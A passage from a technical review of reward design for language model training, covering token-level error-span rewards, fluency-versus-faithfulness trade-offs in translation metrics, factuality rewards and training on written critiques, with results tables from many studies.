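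Adding a score for the whole output may also stop the standard weights from rewarding an empty translation as highly as a perfect one. But the report has no run without the span rewards, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

The largest model's average MetricX penalty fell from 4.04 to 3.09 over 55 language pairs. Human annotators used MQM to score ten of the pairs and confirmed an improvement in seven, including a drop from 4.7 to 3.1 for English–Marathi. Their scores for the two pairs into German hardly changed, although the MetricX penalty for English–German had fallen by about a quarter on a different test set. Japanese–English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, mainly because the model mistranslated more names.

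### Letting the score set the direction

Jin and colleagues use error marks more cautiously. The score sets the direction of each update, and the marks change only its strength. Claude Opus 4.8 produces both the score and the marks by reading a web application's code without running it.

The score depends on how far a program gets. A program with an invalid format or a serious source error gets 0, and one that can't run gets 0.1. Any other program gets

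$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the sum of its penalties, capped just below 1. A missing core feature costs 0.35, for example, and a badly implemented rule costs 0.12. A program with both faults has $P = 0.47$ and a score of about 0.62.

GRPO compares eight programs for each request. As described earlier, tokens in below-average programs get a weight of 3 in directly implicated code and 1.5 in related code, while tokens in unmarked code in above-average programs get a weight of 1.2.

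The team then compared several versions, all starting from the same fine-tuned model. The figures are pass rates on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive applications:

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 if every requirement passes, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Graded score | 33.00% |
| Graded score, with marked code always penalised | 37.00% |
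| Graded score, with weights that depend on the advantage | 41.25% |

The binary reward probably failed because it rarely distinguished between programs. If a model has a 5% chance of meeting every requirement, all eight attempts fail about two thirds of the time. They then get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. A graded score can still rank eight failed attempts. Here, using one added 6 points, and including the marks added another 8.25.

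Penalising marked code in every program removed about half of that second gain. Suppose three programs in a group of four can't run and score 0.1, while the fourth works apart from a faulty save button and scores 0.8. The fourth has an advantage of about +1.73, so the model should learn to write more programs like it. But a fixed penalty lowers the probability of its save-button code, most of which may be correct. A program that leaves out the button has no such code to mark, so the token penalties could favour omitting a feature over nearly getting it right. Jin and colleagues give the more general explanation that a fixed penalty can override the direction set by comparing the programs.

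The 8.25-point gain is among the strongest evidence for span feedback in reinforcement learning, and the benchmark's scoring is separate from the training judge. But none of the reported versions puts the same weights on randomly chosen code, so part of the gain could come from the weighting itself. The weights don't average to 1. For example, if 10% of the tokens are directly implicated in faults and another 20% are related code, the average weight is 1.3 in a below-average program and 1.14 in an above-average one. The model therefore learns relatively more from bad programs, wherever the marks are. Random marks of the same length would show how much this matters. Kreutzer and colleagues ran that kind of control in their fine-tuning study, and real marks beat random ones.

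*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of position, though it uses separate rewards rather than annotated errors. In tool calling, for example, one reward checks only the tags around a call, so the method concentrates that reward on the tokens that determine it. The comparison method computes the same advantages but spreads each one over the whole output. Concentrating the advantages gave better average results on all three tasks and all six models.

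### When the marks have to be precise

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, apply token rewards to answers that should stick to a supplied document. A judging model extracts the factual claims, checks each against the document and finds the smallest wrong part. If the answer says that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, only "11.4%" gets a penalty. With $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are:

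$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{any other token} \end{cases}$$

In an answer with 2 wrong tokens and 20 supported ones, each wrong token gets an advantage of −1 and each supported token gets +0.1, so the total is zero. If an answer has no errors, all its advantages are zero, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe facts.

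Li and colleagues compared this with GRPO using one score per answer, the share of its claims that are correct. They also damaged their own method in several ways. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on financial questions. The last column multiplies the share of answers without a hallucination by a measure of how much information they keep relative to the untrained model's answers:

| Training | No hallucination | Information kept | Product |
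|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one score per answer | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| Misses 20% of wrong tokens | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7% |
| Penalises the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Marks 20% of supported tokens as wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2% |
| No reward for supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2% |

Token rewards worked better than the single score when the marks were precise, even when a fifth of the errors went unmarked. They worked worse than the single score when the spans were too long or many of the marks were false. The false-mark test is harsh. Wrong tokens made up under 3% of an average answer before training, so the false marks probably outnumbered the real ones. This test is also the closest these experiments come to a random-span control, and its result suggests that the positions of the marks matter.

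In a human check, 81.3% of the claims the judge flagged as hallucinated were hallucinated, and within those correctly flagged claims, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were marked correctly. Current translation annotators are much less precise and tend to mark too much of the surrounding text. Checking a figure against a document is easier than deciding which words of a translation are wrong, so these gains may not carry over to translation.

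The advantage also varied with the model. When a separate judge compared answers to the financial questions, GRPO's answers won 37.2% of the time for Qwen3-8B but 57.7% for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

BALTO penalises wrong tokens even in the best answer of a group, which is close to what Jin and colleagues found harmful. The methods differ in what they do with a marked token in an otherwise good output:

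| Method | Marked token in a good output |
|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues | Goes down if the reward falls short of what the value model expected |
| *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | Goes down if the mark outweighs the output's advantage |
| Jin and colleagues | Goes up, but less than the unmarked tokens |
| BALTO | Goes down, while supported facts in the same answer go up |

The reward for supported facts may explain why the penalty works in BALTO, since removing that reward cut the product in the table from 53.6% to 28.2%. The kind of error probably matters too. When a percentage is wrong, the error is confined to that number, and the model can replace it without changing the rest of the sentence. A broken button may depend on code in several places, and Jin and colleagues deliberately extend their marks to code that could be correct. Neither team tested the other's rule on its own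 task.

Developers can also use spans to train the judge and then give each output a single score. In *HARPO* (2026), adding span labels to a judge's training helped it locate hallucinations but did little to help it decide whether a response contained any. Its F1 rose from 44.43% to 50.38% on the first task and from 77.40% to 78.08% on the second.

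## How do models trade fluency against faithfulness?

The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" is about a female teacher. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits her gender, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, give this as an example of a conflict between fluency and faithfulness that even a perfect translator can't avoid. Japanese honorifics are harder still, because an English version that conveyed all of them would have to keep explaining the speakers' social relationship. A translator who wants fluent English will leave most of that out, which makes the translation less faithful.

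### Why a perfect system still has to choose

Flamich and colleagues call faithfulness "accuracy" and measure it by comparing each translation with its source or a reference translation. Their version of fluency, "naturalness", describes a whole system rather than a single sentence. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could distinguish its outputs, taken together, from ordinary text in the target language. A system that ignored the source and printed random sentences from German newspapers would meet this definition but be useless for translation.

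Let $\Delta(Q)$ be the average inaccuracy of a system $Q$, and let $D(Q_y, R_y)$ be the distance between the distribution of its outputs and that of ordinary text. The best accuracy available to a system with naturalness of at least $N$ is then

$$A(N) = \max_{Q}\{-\Delta(Q)\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N$$

The best achievable accuracy can't rise as the required naturalness $N$ rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. Flamich and colleagues prove that the curve relating the two is concave for suitable measures of distance. Near either end of the curve, a small gain in one quality therefore requires giving up more and more of the other.

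A flat curve would satisfy both conditions, so the researchers need a separate argument that accuracy and naturalness conflict. The distribution of a perfectly accurate system's outputs depends on the texts it translates, but they argue that what counts as natural English should not depend on whether the source was German or Japanese. The system's outputs would then match the distribution of natural English only by coincidence, so perfect accuracy almost never comes with perfect naturalness. The argument doesn't establish how large the conflict is, though they expect it to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and stronger between German and Japanese. Their definition also counts differences in subject matter as unnatural, unless a developer chooses comparison text on the same subjects.

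To see the curve, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 translations of each sentence in WMT24's English–German test set. They then picked the best translation of each sentence under many different weightings of accuracy and naturalness, measuring naturalness by how well a small language model could predict the text. The picks formed a curve of the expected shape, and the systems entered in WMT24 fell below it.

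Human MQM annotations showed a similar pattern. Among the weaker systems, the more faithful ones were usually more fluent too, but among the best systems, especially for English–German and Japanese–Chinese, the more faithful ones tended to be less fluent. A model well below the trade-off curve can therefore improve in both qualities, so an experiment in which both improve doesn't refute the trade-off.

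### The exchange rate inside a score

The two leaflet translations from earlier, one with the wrong dose and one with five small language errors, tie under the WMT weights, although the first loses all its points for faithfulness and the second for fluency. A point of either kind counts the same in the total, but with typed error spans a developer can set a different exchange rate:

$$\text{penalty} = w_{\text{faith}}\,P_{\text{faith}} + w_{\text{flu}}\,P_{\text{flu}}$$

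For a medical leaflet, weights of 2 for faithfulness and 1 for fluency would give the wrong dose a penalty of 10 and the language errors a penalty of 5. Flamich and colleagues suggest that legal and scientific texts call for more faithfulness, while literary translation may benefit from a more natural flow. WMT's 2026 annotations lack the error types needed to apply such weights.

Equal weights also don't mean equal influence. Suppose a model samples four translations of one sentence and GRPO compares their total penalties:

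| Translation | Faithfulness penalty | Fluency penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1.21 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | −6 | −1.21 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −0.73 |

Training reinforces the least fluent translation and discourages the most fluent one. Faithfulness determines the direction of every update here because faithfulness penalties vary more within the group than fluency penalties do. The developer may want this, but the effect isn't apparent from the formula for the score.

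Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found the same effect in WMT's human rankings. They split the MQM penalties for five test sets from 2023 and 2024 into faithfulness and fluency. The average faithfulness penalty varied more between systems (variance 0.36) than the average fluency penalty (0.12). In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was more faithful and the other more fluent. The total MQM score favoured the more faithful system in 86% of those pairs.

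### Which side current metrics favour

Automatic metrics mostly lean the same way. This table covers only the pairs in which faithfulness and fluency disagree:

| Judge | Sides with the more faithful system |
|---|---|
| Human MQM total | 86% |
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% |
| BLEU | 71% |
| COMET22 | 67% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% |
| Gemma 3, by how well it predicts the text | 38% |
| FluencyX, trained only on fluency errors | 22% |

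Random guessing would score 50%, so a score near that can mean either that a metric balances fluency and faithfulness or that its choices are noisy. When one system was better on both, BLEU picked it only 74% of the time, while MetricX-24 picked it 94% of the time. MetricX's 64% is therefore more likely to reflect real sensitivity to fluency.

Shayegh and colleagues also directly estimated how heavily MetricX-24 weighs faithfulness relative to fluency. They compared translations of the same segment that had equal fluency penalties but different faithfulness penalties, and did the reverse. The metric's score changed by 0.38 for each MQM point of faithfulness and by 0.26 for each point of fluency, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The estimate is rough because a version of the metric trained only on faithfulness errors had nearly the same ratio.

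A model trained on such metrics would first learn to correct errors in meaning. Once few of those remained, it could still raise its score by making the text stiffer, as long as each small gain in faithfulness raised the score more than the loss of fluency lowered it. Shayegh and colleagues didn't train a translator to test this, but a WMT24 entry by the company Unbabel fits the prediction. According to Flamich and colleagues, Unbabel had clearly optimised its system for COMET. The system dominated the automatic rankings and had strong human scores for faithfulness, but its fluency was weaker and human raters preferred other systems.

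The bias can also affect which metric a developer chooses as a reward. On WMT's own system pairs, CometKiwi XXL ranked systems correctly more often than a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained (88.9% against 86.2%). They then built a more balanced test from artificial systems. One artificial system received the most faithful available translation of every segment, another received the second most faithful, and so on. They built a matching set of systems for fluency. On this test, MetricX was more accurate than CometKiwi XXL (83.3% against 80.5%).

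Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that such artificial systems are unlike real ones and distort the test. They keep the real systems and give some more weight than others to reach a chosen balance:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance of faithfulness penalties}}{\text{variance of faithfulness penalties} + \text{variance of fluency penalties}}$$

With the average variances above, $\beta$ would be 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. As $\beta$ varied, the ranking of several versions of xCOMET and MetricX changed repeatedly on the 2023 Chinese–English data but stayed largely stable on the 2024 English–German data.

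They also question whether an even balance should be the goal, since nobody knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like. They advise developers to write a few pairs of translations, one slightly more faithful and the other slightly more fluent, and decide which they prefer in each pair. Developers can then adjust $\beta$ until the evaluation favours metrics that share their preferences. The value of $\beta$ doesn't carry over between datasets, and removing a random system can still change the rankings.

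### Separate rewards for separate faults

Wu and colleagues set the exchange rate during training instead. Their method, fine-grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), uses one reward model for each kind of fault. For answering questions from supplied passages, there are three:

| Reward model | What it checks | Unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence | Clause | 0.3 |
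| Factuality | False or unverifiable statements | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

PPO then trains the generator on a combined reward for each token:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Reward model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ units. Its reward for unit $j$, multiplied by the weight $w_k$, goes to the unit's last token, at position $T_j^k$. In the last term, the separate constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wu and colleagues include this penalty to keep the text fluent.

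They first tested the method with a single kind of fault, toxicity. GPT-2 continued prompts known to draw out toxic text, and a toxicity detector scored either the finished text or the change after each sentence. Toxicity below is the highest among four samples, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent text:

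| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The last row shows that GPT-2 can become less toxic without losing fluency, although it did lose some in the second row. Both kinds of reward set the same goal, as explained earlier, and differed only in credit assignment, so penalties on harmless words may explain the loss. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency because repetitive text can score well, but the variety of word sequences hardly changed.

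In question answering, the comparison was with a reward model trained on people's overall preferences between answers. All the training started from the same fine-tuned model, T5-large. The figures come from the three typed reward models, which give a share of passing units for relevance and factuality and an open-ended score for completeness:

| Training | Relevant clauses | Factual sentences | Completeness |
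|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Three typed rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These judges favour the typed method because it trained on them, but human annotators who marked errors in 200 answers found the same pattern. Preference training greatly reduced factual errors but made answers less relevant, more repetitive and less coherent than the starting model's. The typed rewards reduced factual errors further without that side effect.

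When annotators compared whole answers, they preferred the typed method in 61 cases (30.5%) and preference training in 49 (24.5%), and rated the other 45% as ties. Chance could easily produce a gap this small. The preference reward model was also much less accurate than the typed ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well a good single score would have done.

### Changing the weights

The weights make it possible to work out what a sentence is worth. A true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice. Wu and colleagues tried three relevance weights and left the other two unchanged:

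| Relevance weight | Value of that sentence | Relevant clauses | Factual sentences | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

At the lowest weight, such a sentence gains more reward than it loses even before the completeness reward is counted, and the answers are the longest. The added sentences probably also account for some of the rise in factuality. More than 80% of the factual errors that people marked were in direct answers to the question. Background copied from the passages is usually free of such errors, so adding it raises the share of factual sentences even if the direct answer stays wrong.

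Removing each reward model in turn shows what it had been holding back. These results are from the development set:

| Rewards used | Relevant clauses | Factual sentences | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

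Removing the relevance reward lowered the model's ROUGE score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 44.3 to 38.5. Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Without the completeness reward, its answers were short and mostly correct but left out relevant information.

The rewards also conflicted during ordinary training. Relevance rose for about 250 steps while completeness fell, and then both reversed. This only partly reflects a tradeoff between fluency and faithfulness, because the relevance model counts incoherent clauses and well-written digressions as the same type of error. Labeling them as separate span types would let a developer weight them differently.

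### Fewer errors or fewer statements?

A model can also become more faithful by saying less. Suppose its answers contain 20 true and 20 false claims, for a precision of 50%. It could reach 75% by replacing 10 false claims with true ones, which gives 30 true and 10 false, or by dropping 8 true and 16 false claims, which leaves 12 true and 4 false. Precision is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires counting the true claims.

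Mask-DPO's biographies, for example, lost correct facts as well as false ones. Omitting a fact can be the right choice when the model lacks the information. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an all-or-nothing factuality reward turned 20% to 50% of wrong short answers into "I do not know" and largely preserved the correct ones. However, the reader of a biography may miss the correct facts that were left out.

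Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this with a reward that has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{judge prefers the answer})$$

An automatic checker counts the claims in the answer ($T$) and those that web searches support ($F$). The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model, which discourages irrelevant or unhelpful answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answer was better than the original's:

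| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

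All of these models made more supported claims than before, so none gained precision by saying less. But with only the precision and detail rewards, many of the claims were irrelevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Most of the helpfulness lost in training for factuality was therefore avoidable. DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. Those pairs also ignored relevance, so the low win rate may be due as much to the choice of pairs as to DPO itself. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly adds a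 general quality reward and a length penalty to its factuality reward.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tried to reproduce this line of work in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, with much less encouraging results. They retrained five factuality methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, on the same base model. Apart from one small gain and one artefact of very short answers, none was significantly better than the untrained model. The artefact came from FAITH, which had the highest precision, at 37.4%, but whose biographies contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 before training.

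The original paper on FLAME, another of the five, reported that factuality training did not reduce helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the comparison between FLAME and a model trained without the factuality steps, FLAME's win rate was 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%. They had to replace some unreleased parts, which could account for some of the difference.

Their test of Chen and colleagues' method is weaker evidence, because it used only a tenth of the original training steps and updated a small set of added weights. In this short run, 36% of the biographies contained true claims that didn't address the prompt. But filtering out irrelevant claims removed about 12% of the untrained model's supported claims in biographies and 11% of the trained model's, so training hadn't made the problem worse there. On more general instructions, filtering removed 20% of the untrained model's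 supported claims and 25% of the trained model's.

The automatic scores also depend on how researchers treat answers that make no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out would have raised FAITH's precision on general instructions from 10.1% to 78.1%. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside any factuality score, and checking whether the claims are relevant.

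### Experiments that measured the side effects

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, made several of these checks. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect likely hallucinations from Gemma 3's internal activations. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes rewarded good retractions and corrections.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but that included choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections and inserting it into the answer. The trained model on its own accounted for only 10 percentage points, with little loss elsewhere. It made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and its answers won 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons judged by Gemini. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. With corrections inserted,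 the number of claims fell to 59.1, about 7% fewer.

*KuaFu* (2026) reports a larger gain on a narrower task, answering questions about long records of user behaviour that the system has compressed. Its reward model checks for fabrication, omission, wrong timing and faulty reasoning, and also scores completeness. Training reduced fabrication from 33.5% to 4.5% and raised the share of fully correct answers from 56% to 90%. Completeness stayed at about 91.5%, though missed or incomplete answers increased slightly. A judge separate from the reward model scored these results, and human evaluation showed the same trend. The model could check its answers against a fixed record, so it had less need to trade accuracy against detail than it would when writing from memory.

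The clearest sign of a real conflict comes from *HARPO*, whose judge marks hallucinated spans and also compares the quality of writing. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B on each goal alone and on both together:

| Training | Hallucinated summaries | Creative-writing score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
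| Average of the two rewards | 3.73% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

Training for either goal alone hurt the other. Training only against hallucinations also made the summaries shorter, so part of the gain in faithfulness probably came from saying less, while training only for writing made them progressively longer. HARPO improved on the untrained model on every measure, which suggests that the model had started well short of its best possible balance. Near the faithful end of the trade-off, further gains in faithfulness came with large losses in writing quality. Moving from HARPO to the hallucination reward alone reduced hallucination by another 0.36 points but lowered the creative writing score by 17.8 points.

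HARPO doesn't set a fixed exchange rate between the two goals. An answer with no marked spans gets a hallucination reward of 1 plus its writing reward. An answer with marked spans gets only a penalty equal to the share of its text that is marked. Suppose writing rewards run from 0 to 1, and compare a dull answer that has no errors with a brilliant one in which 5% of the text is hallucinated:

| Rule | Dull, no errors | Brilliant, 5% hallucinated |
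|---|---|---|
| Average of the two rewards | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | (−0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.475 |
| HARPO | 1 + 0 = 1 | −0.05 |

Averaging makes them nearly equal, whereas under HARPO good style can't make up for a marked error. This also makes false marks harmful, because one wrongly marked phrase cancels the whole writing reward.

The rule doesn't explain all of HARPO's advantage, because the order of the training data also shifts the balance. Training starts with mostly creative tasks and gradually shifts to factual ones. When the developers kept the rule but mixed the tasks at random, 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations, slightly more than with simple averaging. Reversing the order raised the hallucination rate to 9.64% and gave a creative-writing score of 34.30%. The developers ran each experiment only once. The judge that supplied the rewards also measured the hallucinations, so the reported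 rates may be too low for the trained models.

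## What does a written critique add to a marked span?

A reviewer of the leaflet with the wrong dose might write, "'Ten drops' is wrong. The source gives the dose in tablets, so this should be 'two tablets'." If a model improves after training on such comments, the improvement could come from the error's location, the reason or the correction. Most experiments supply all three together, so it is hard to tell how much the reason contributes.

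### A judge that explains its marks

In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a judge that writes comments of this kind. They trained it without human annotations, on errors that GPT-4 made on purpose. GPT-4 first wrote 10,000 sentences from 100 domains. The team then specified the number, type and severity of errors for each sentence, and GPT-4 returned a damaged version with each error located and explained. GPT-4 also paraphrased the original sentence to serve as the reference, because otherwise the judge could have found the errors just by looking for words that differed.

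The planted errors don't always match their labels. In the paper's example, the team asked for a grammar error and got the phrase "making the reader bored with too many details", which is grammatical but changes the meaning.

The team fine-tuned LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, to produce the full report from the reference $r$ and the text under review $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(\text{type}, \text{location}, \text{severity}, \text{explanation} \mid r, y)$$

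The score is then calculated from the WMT weights for major and minor errors. InstructScore does not take the source text as input, so it can only score a translation that has a reference translation.

The first version of the judge often went wrong, and the researchers sorted its failures into ten kinds. In one report, it criticised a translation for the phrase "whole family loves reading", which was in the reference but not in the translation. To correct such failures, the researchers sampled several reports on each real system output and had GPT-4 check them with simple questions, such as whether the explanation fits the error type. Each report's score was the share of its fields that were correct. A report on four errors has 16 fields, so if one error is imaginary (four wrong fields) and another has the wrong severity, the score is 11/16. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on the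 highest-scoring report for each output.

Three people checked the judge's reports on 100 Chinese–English translations before and after this step. The share of correct explanations rose from 75.6% to 86.1%. The Kendall correlation between the judge's scores and human scores hardly changed, going from 0.404 to 0.403. One likely reason is that the judge writes the severity of each error before the explanation, so the explanation can't affect the severity.

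InstructScore achieved a correlation of 0.403, higher than a GPT-4 prompt (0.382) and slightly lower than COMET22 (0.428), which was trained on human ratings. It did less well on English–German, where judges based on GPT-3.5 outperformed it.

Like other judges, InstructScore improves a generator only when another model learns from its output. A developer who uses only the score discards the explanations.

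### Training on the revised text

The most direct way to use a critique is to have a model carry it out and then train on the result. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A model summarises a post.
2. A person describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model writes five revisions that try to follow the comment.
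4. The model judges which revision follows it best.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. Because the comment reaches the weights only through the revision, GPT-3 also copies any unnecessary changes in it.

With up to 5,000 comments, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human-written summaries. A reward model trained on preferences then picked the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model. People preferred these to the human-written summaries about 50.8% of the time. Combining comments and preferences also worked better than using either alone.

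These comparisons don't show whether a comment helps by explaining what is wrong or by showing where, because neither preferences nor human-written summaries mark errors. Highlighting a phrase might have led to equally good revisions when the summary stated something false, but it couldn't have helped when the comment was about missing information.

The fourth step is a weak point. Human raters preferred the model's choice over a random revision 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision 65% of the time. In the earlier *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the researchers wrote the comments themselves and picked the revision whose embedding (a numerical representation of its meaning) was closest to the comment. With comments from many annotators, that method did no better than chance.

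Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024), in *xTower*, studied explanations of marked errors in translation. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on GPT-4's explanations of 63,188 errors that people had marked. For the German word "Lawinenschilder" in a sentence about avalanche beacons, the explanation is that the word means "avalanche signs", and the correction is "Lawinensuchgeräte". xTower writes its explanations before the corrected translation, so they can influence it. These are the COMET scores:

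| Translation | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| xTower's correction, human marks | 81.3 | 79.4 |
| xTower's correction, xCOMET marks | 81.3 | 79.0 |
| xTower translating from scratch | 82.2 | 79.5 |

The corrections improved on the originals, but xTower scored slightly higher when it translated the source from scratch, without the draft, marks or explanations. For Hebrew–English, however, correcting a draft with xCOMET's marks scored 78.5, compared with 69.4 from scratch. xTower's base model had no training for Hebrew. None of the reported versions corrects a draft from the marks alone, so the benefit of the explanations is unknown. The largest gains came with the most relevant explanations, but those also tended to accompany the worst drafts, which had the most room for improvement.

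### Searching for a better revision

A single revision often leaves some errors in place. Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*, therefore repeat the process. One model marks the location, type and severity of each error, another revises the text, and the first model marks the revision. If $s$ is the score computed from the marks, the search replaces the current text $y$ with the revision $y'$ with probability

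$$p = \min\left(1,\ \exp\frac{s(y') - s(y)}{n\,T}\right)$$

The search uses simulated annealing, which always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse text to help it escape dead ends. The temperature $T$ starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. With $n = 4$, the value the team chose, a revision that adds one major error has a 21% chance of acceptance in the first round and about 2% in the tenth. Human raters preferred the results of simulated annealing to those of a search that accepted only improvements, by 31% to 22%.

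The more relevant experiment here compares kinds of feedback after a single revision. The table covers only texts in which the first model found an error. Higher is better in every column, including MetricX, which this paper reports as a quality score and not as a penalty:

| Feedback to the revising model | English–German (MetricX) | Chinese–English (MetricX) | Question answering (ROUGE-L) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
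|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 77.0 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| A request to improve the text | 77.1 | 67.7 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| Score | 77.2 | 67.5 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| The fact that there is an error | 77.9 | 67.6 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Location, type and severity | 78.6 | 68.8 | 26.1 | 28.1 |

Detailed marks worked best on every task. Overall, the score helped no more than saying only that there was an error. On Chinese–English, more than half of the gain came from just asking for an improvement.

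Human raters preferred English–German revisions based on marks to those based on a score by 33% to 27%, with the rest tied. With 465 translations and one rater for each, chance could produce a gap of that size. Marks had a much clearer advantage over a plain request to improve, at 39% to 16%.

The team also added the details one at a time. On Chinese–English, giving the location raised MetricX by 0.7 points over reporting only that there was an error, and severity and type each helped further. They didn't add an explanation, so the experiment supports detailed marks but doesn't show whether reasons help. A developer would have to fine-tune a model on the revisions, as Scheurer and colleagues did, to make the improvement permanent.

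### Reading rewards from a minimal correction

Training on a whole revision gives weight to many words that were already right. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, try to concentrate on the words that need to change. They had Claude 2 find the first wrong step in a solution and correct the solution with as few edits as possible. They then trained a smaller model to do the same and used its probabilities as rewards:

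$$r_t = \text{clip}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}) - 0.5,\ \alpha,\ \beta\big)$$

Here $s$ is a known correct solution, which the rewriting model can see. The model gives a high probability to a word it would keep and a low one to a word it would replace. For wrong solutions, the limits are $\alpha = -0.1$ and $\beta = 0$. In the leaflet example, a probability of 2% for "ten" would give −0.48, which clipping raises to −0.1, and a probability of 97% for "patient" would give 0 after clipping. For correct solutions, the limits are 0 and 0.5, so the rewards are never negative.

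The method also trains the generator to imitate the corrected solution, with extra weight on the changed words. The ablations on a model with 13 billion parameters suggest that this part matters most. The figures are accuracy on two sets of general questions and two of mathematics problems:

| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8k | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
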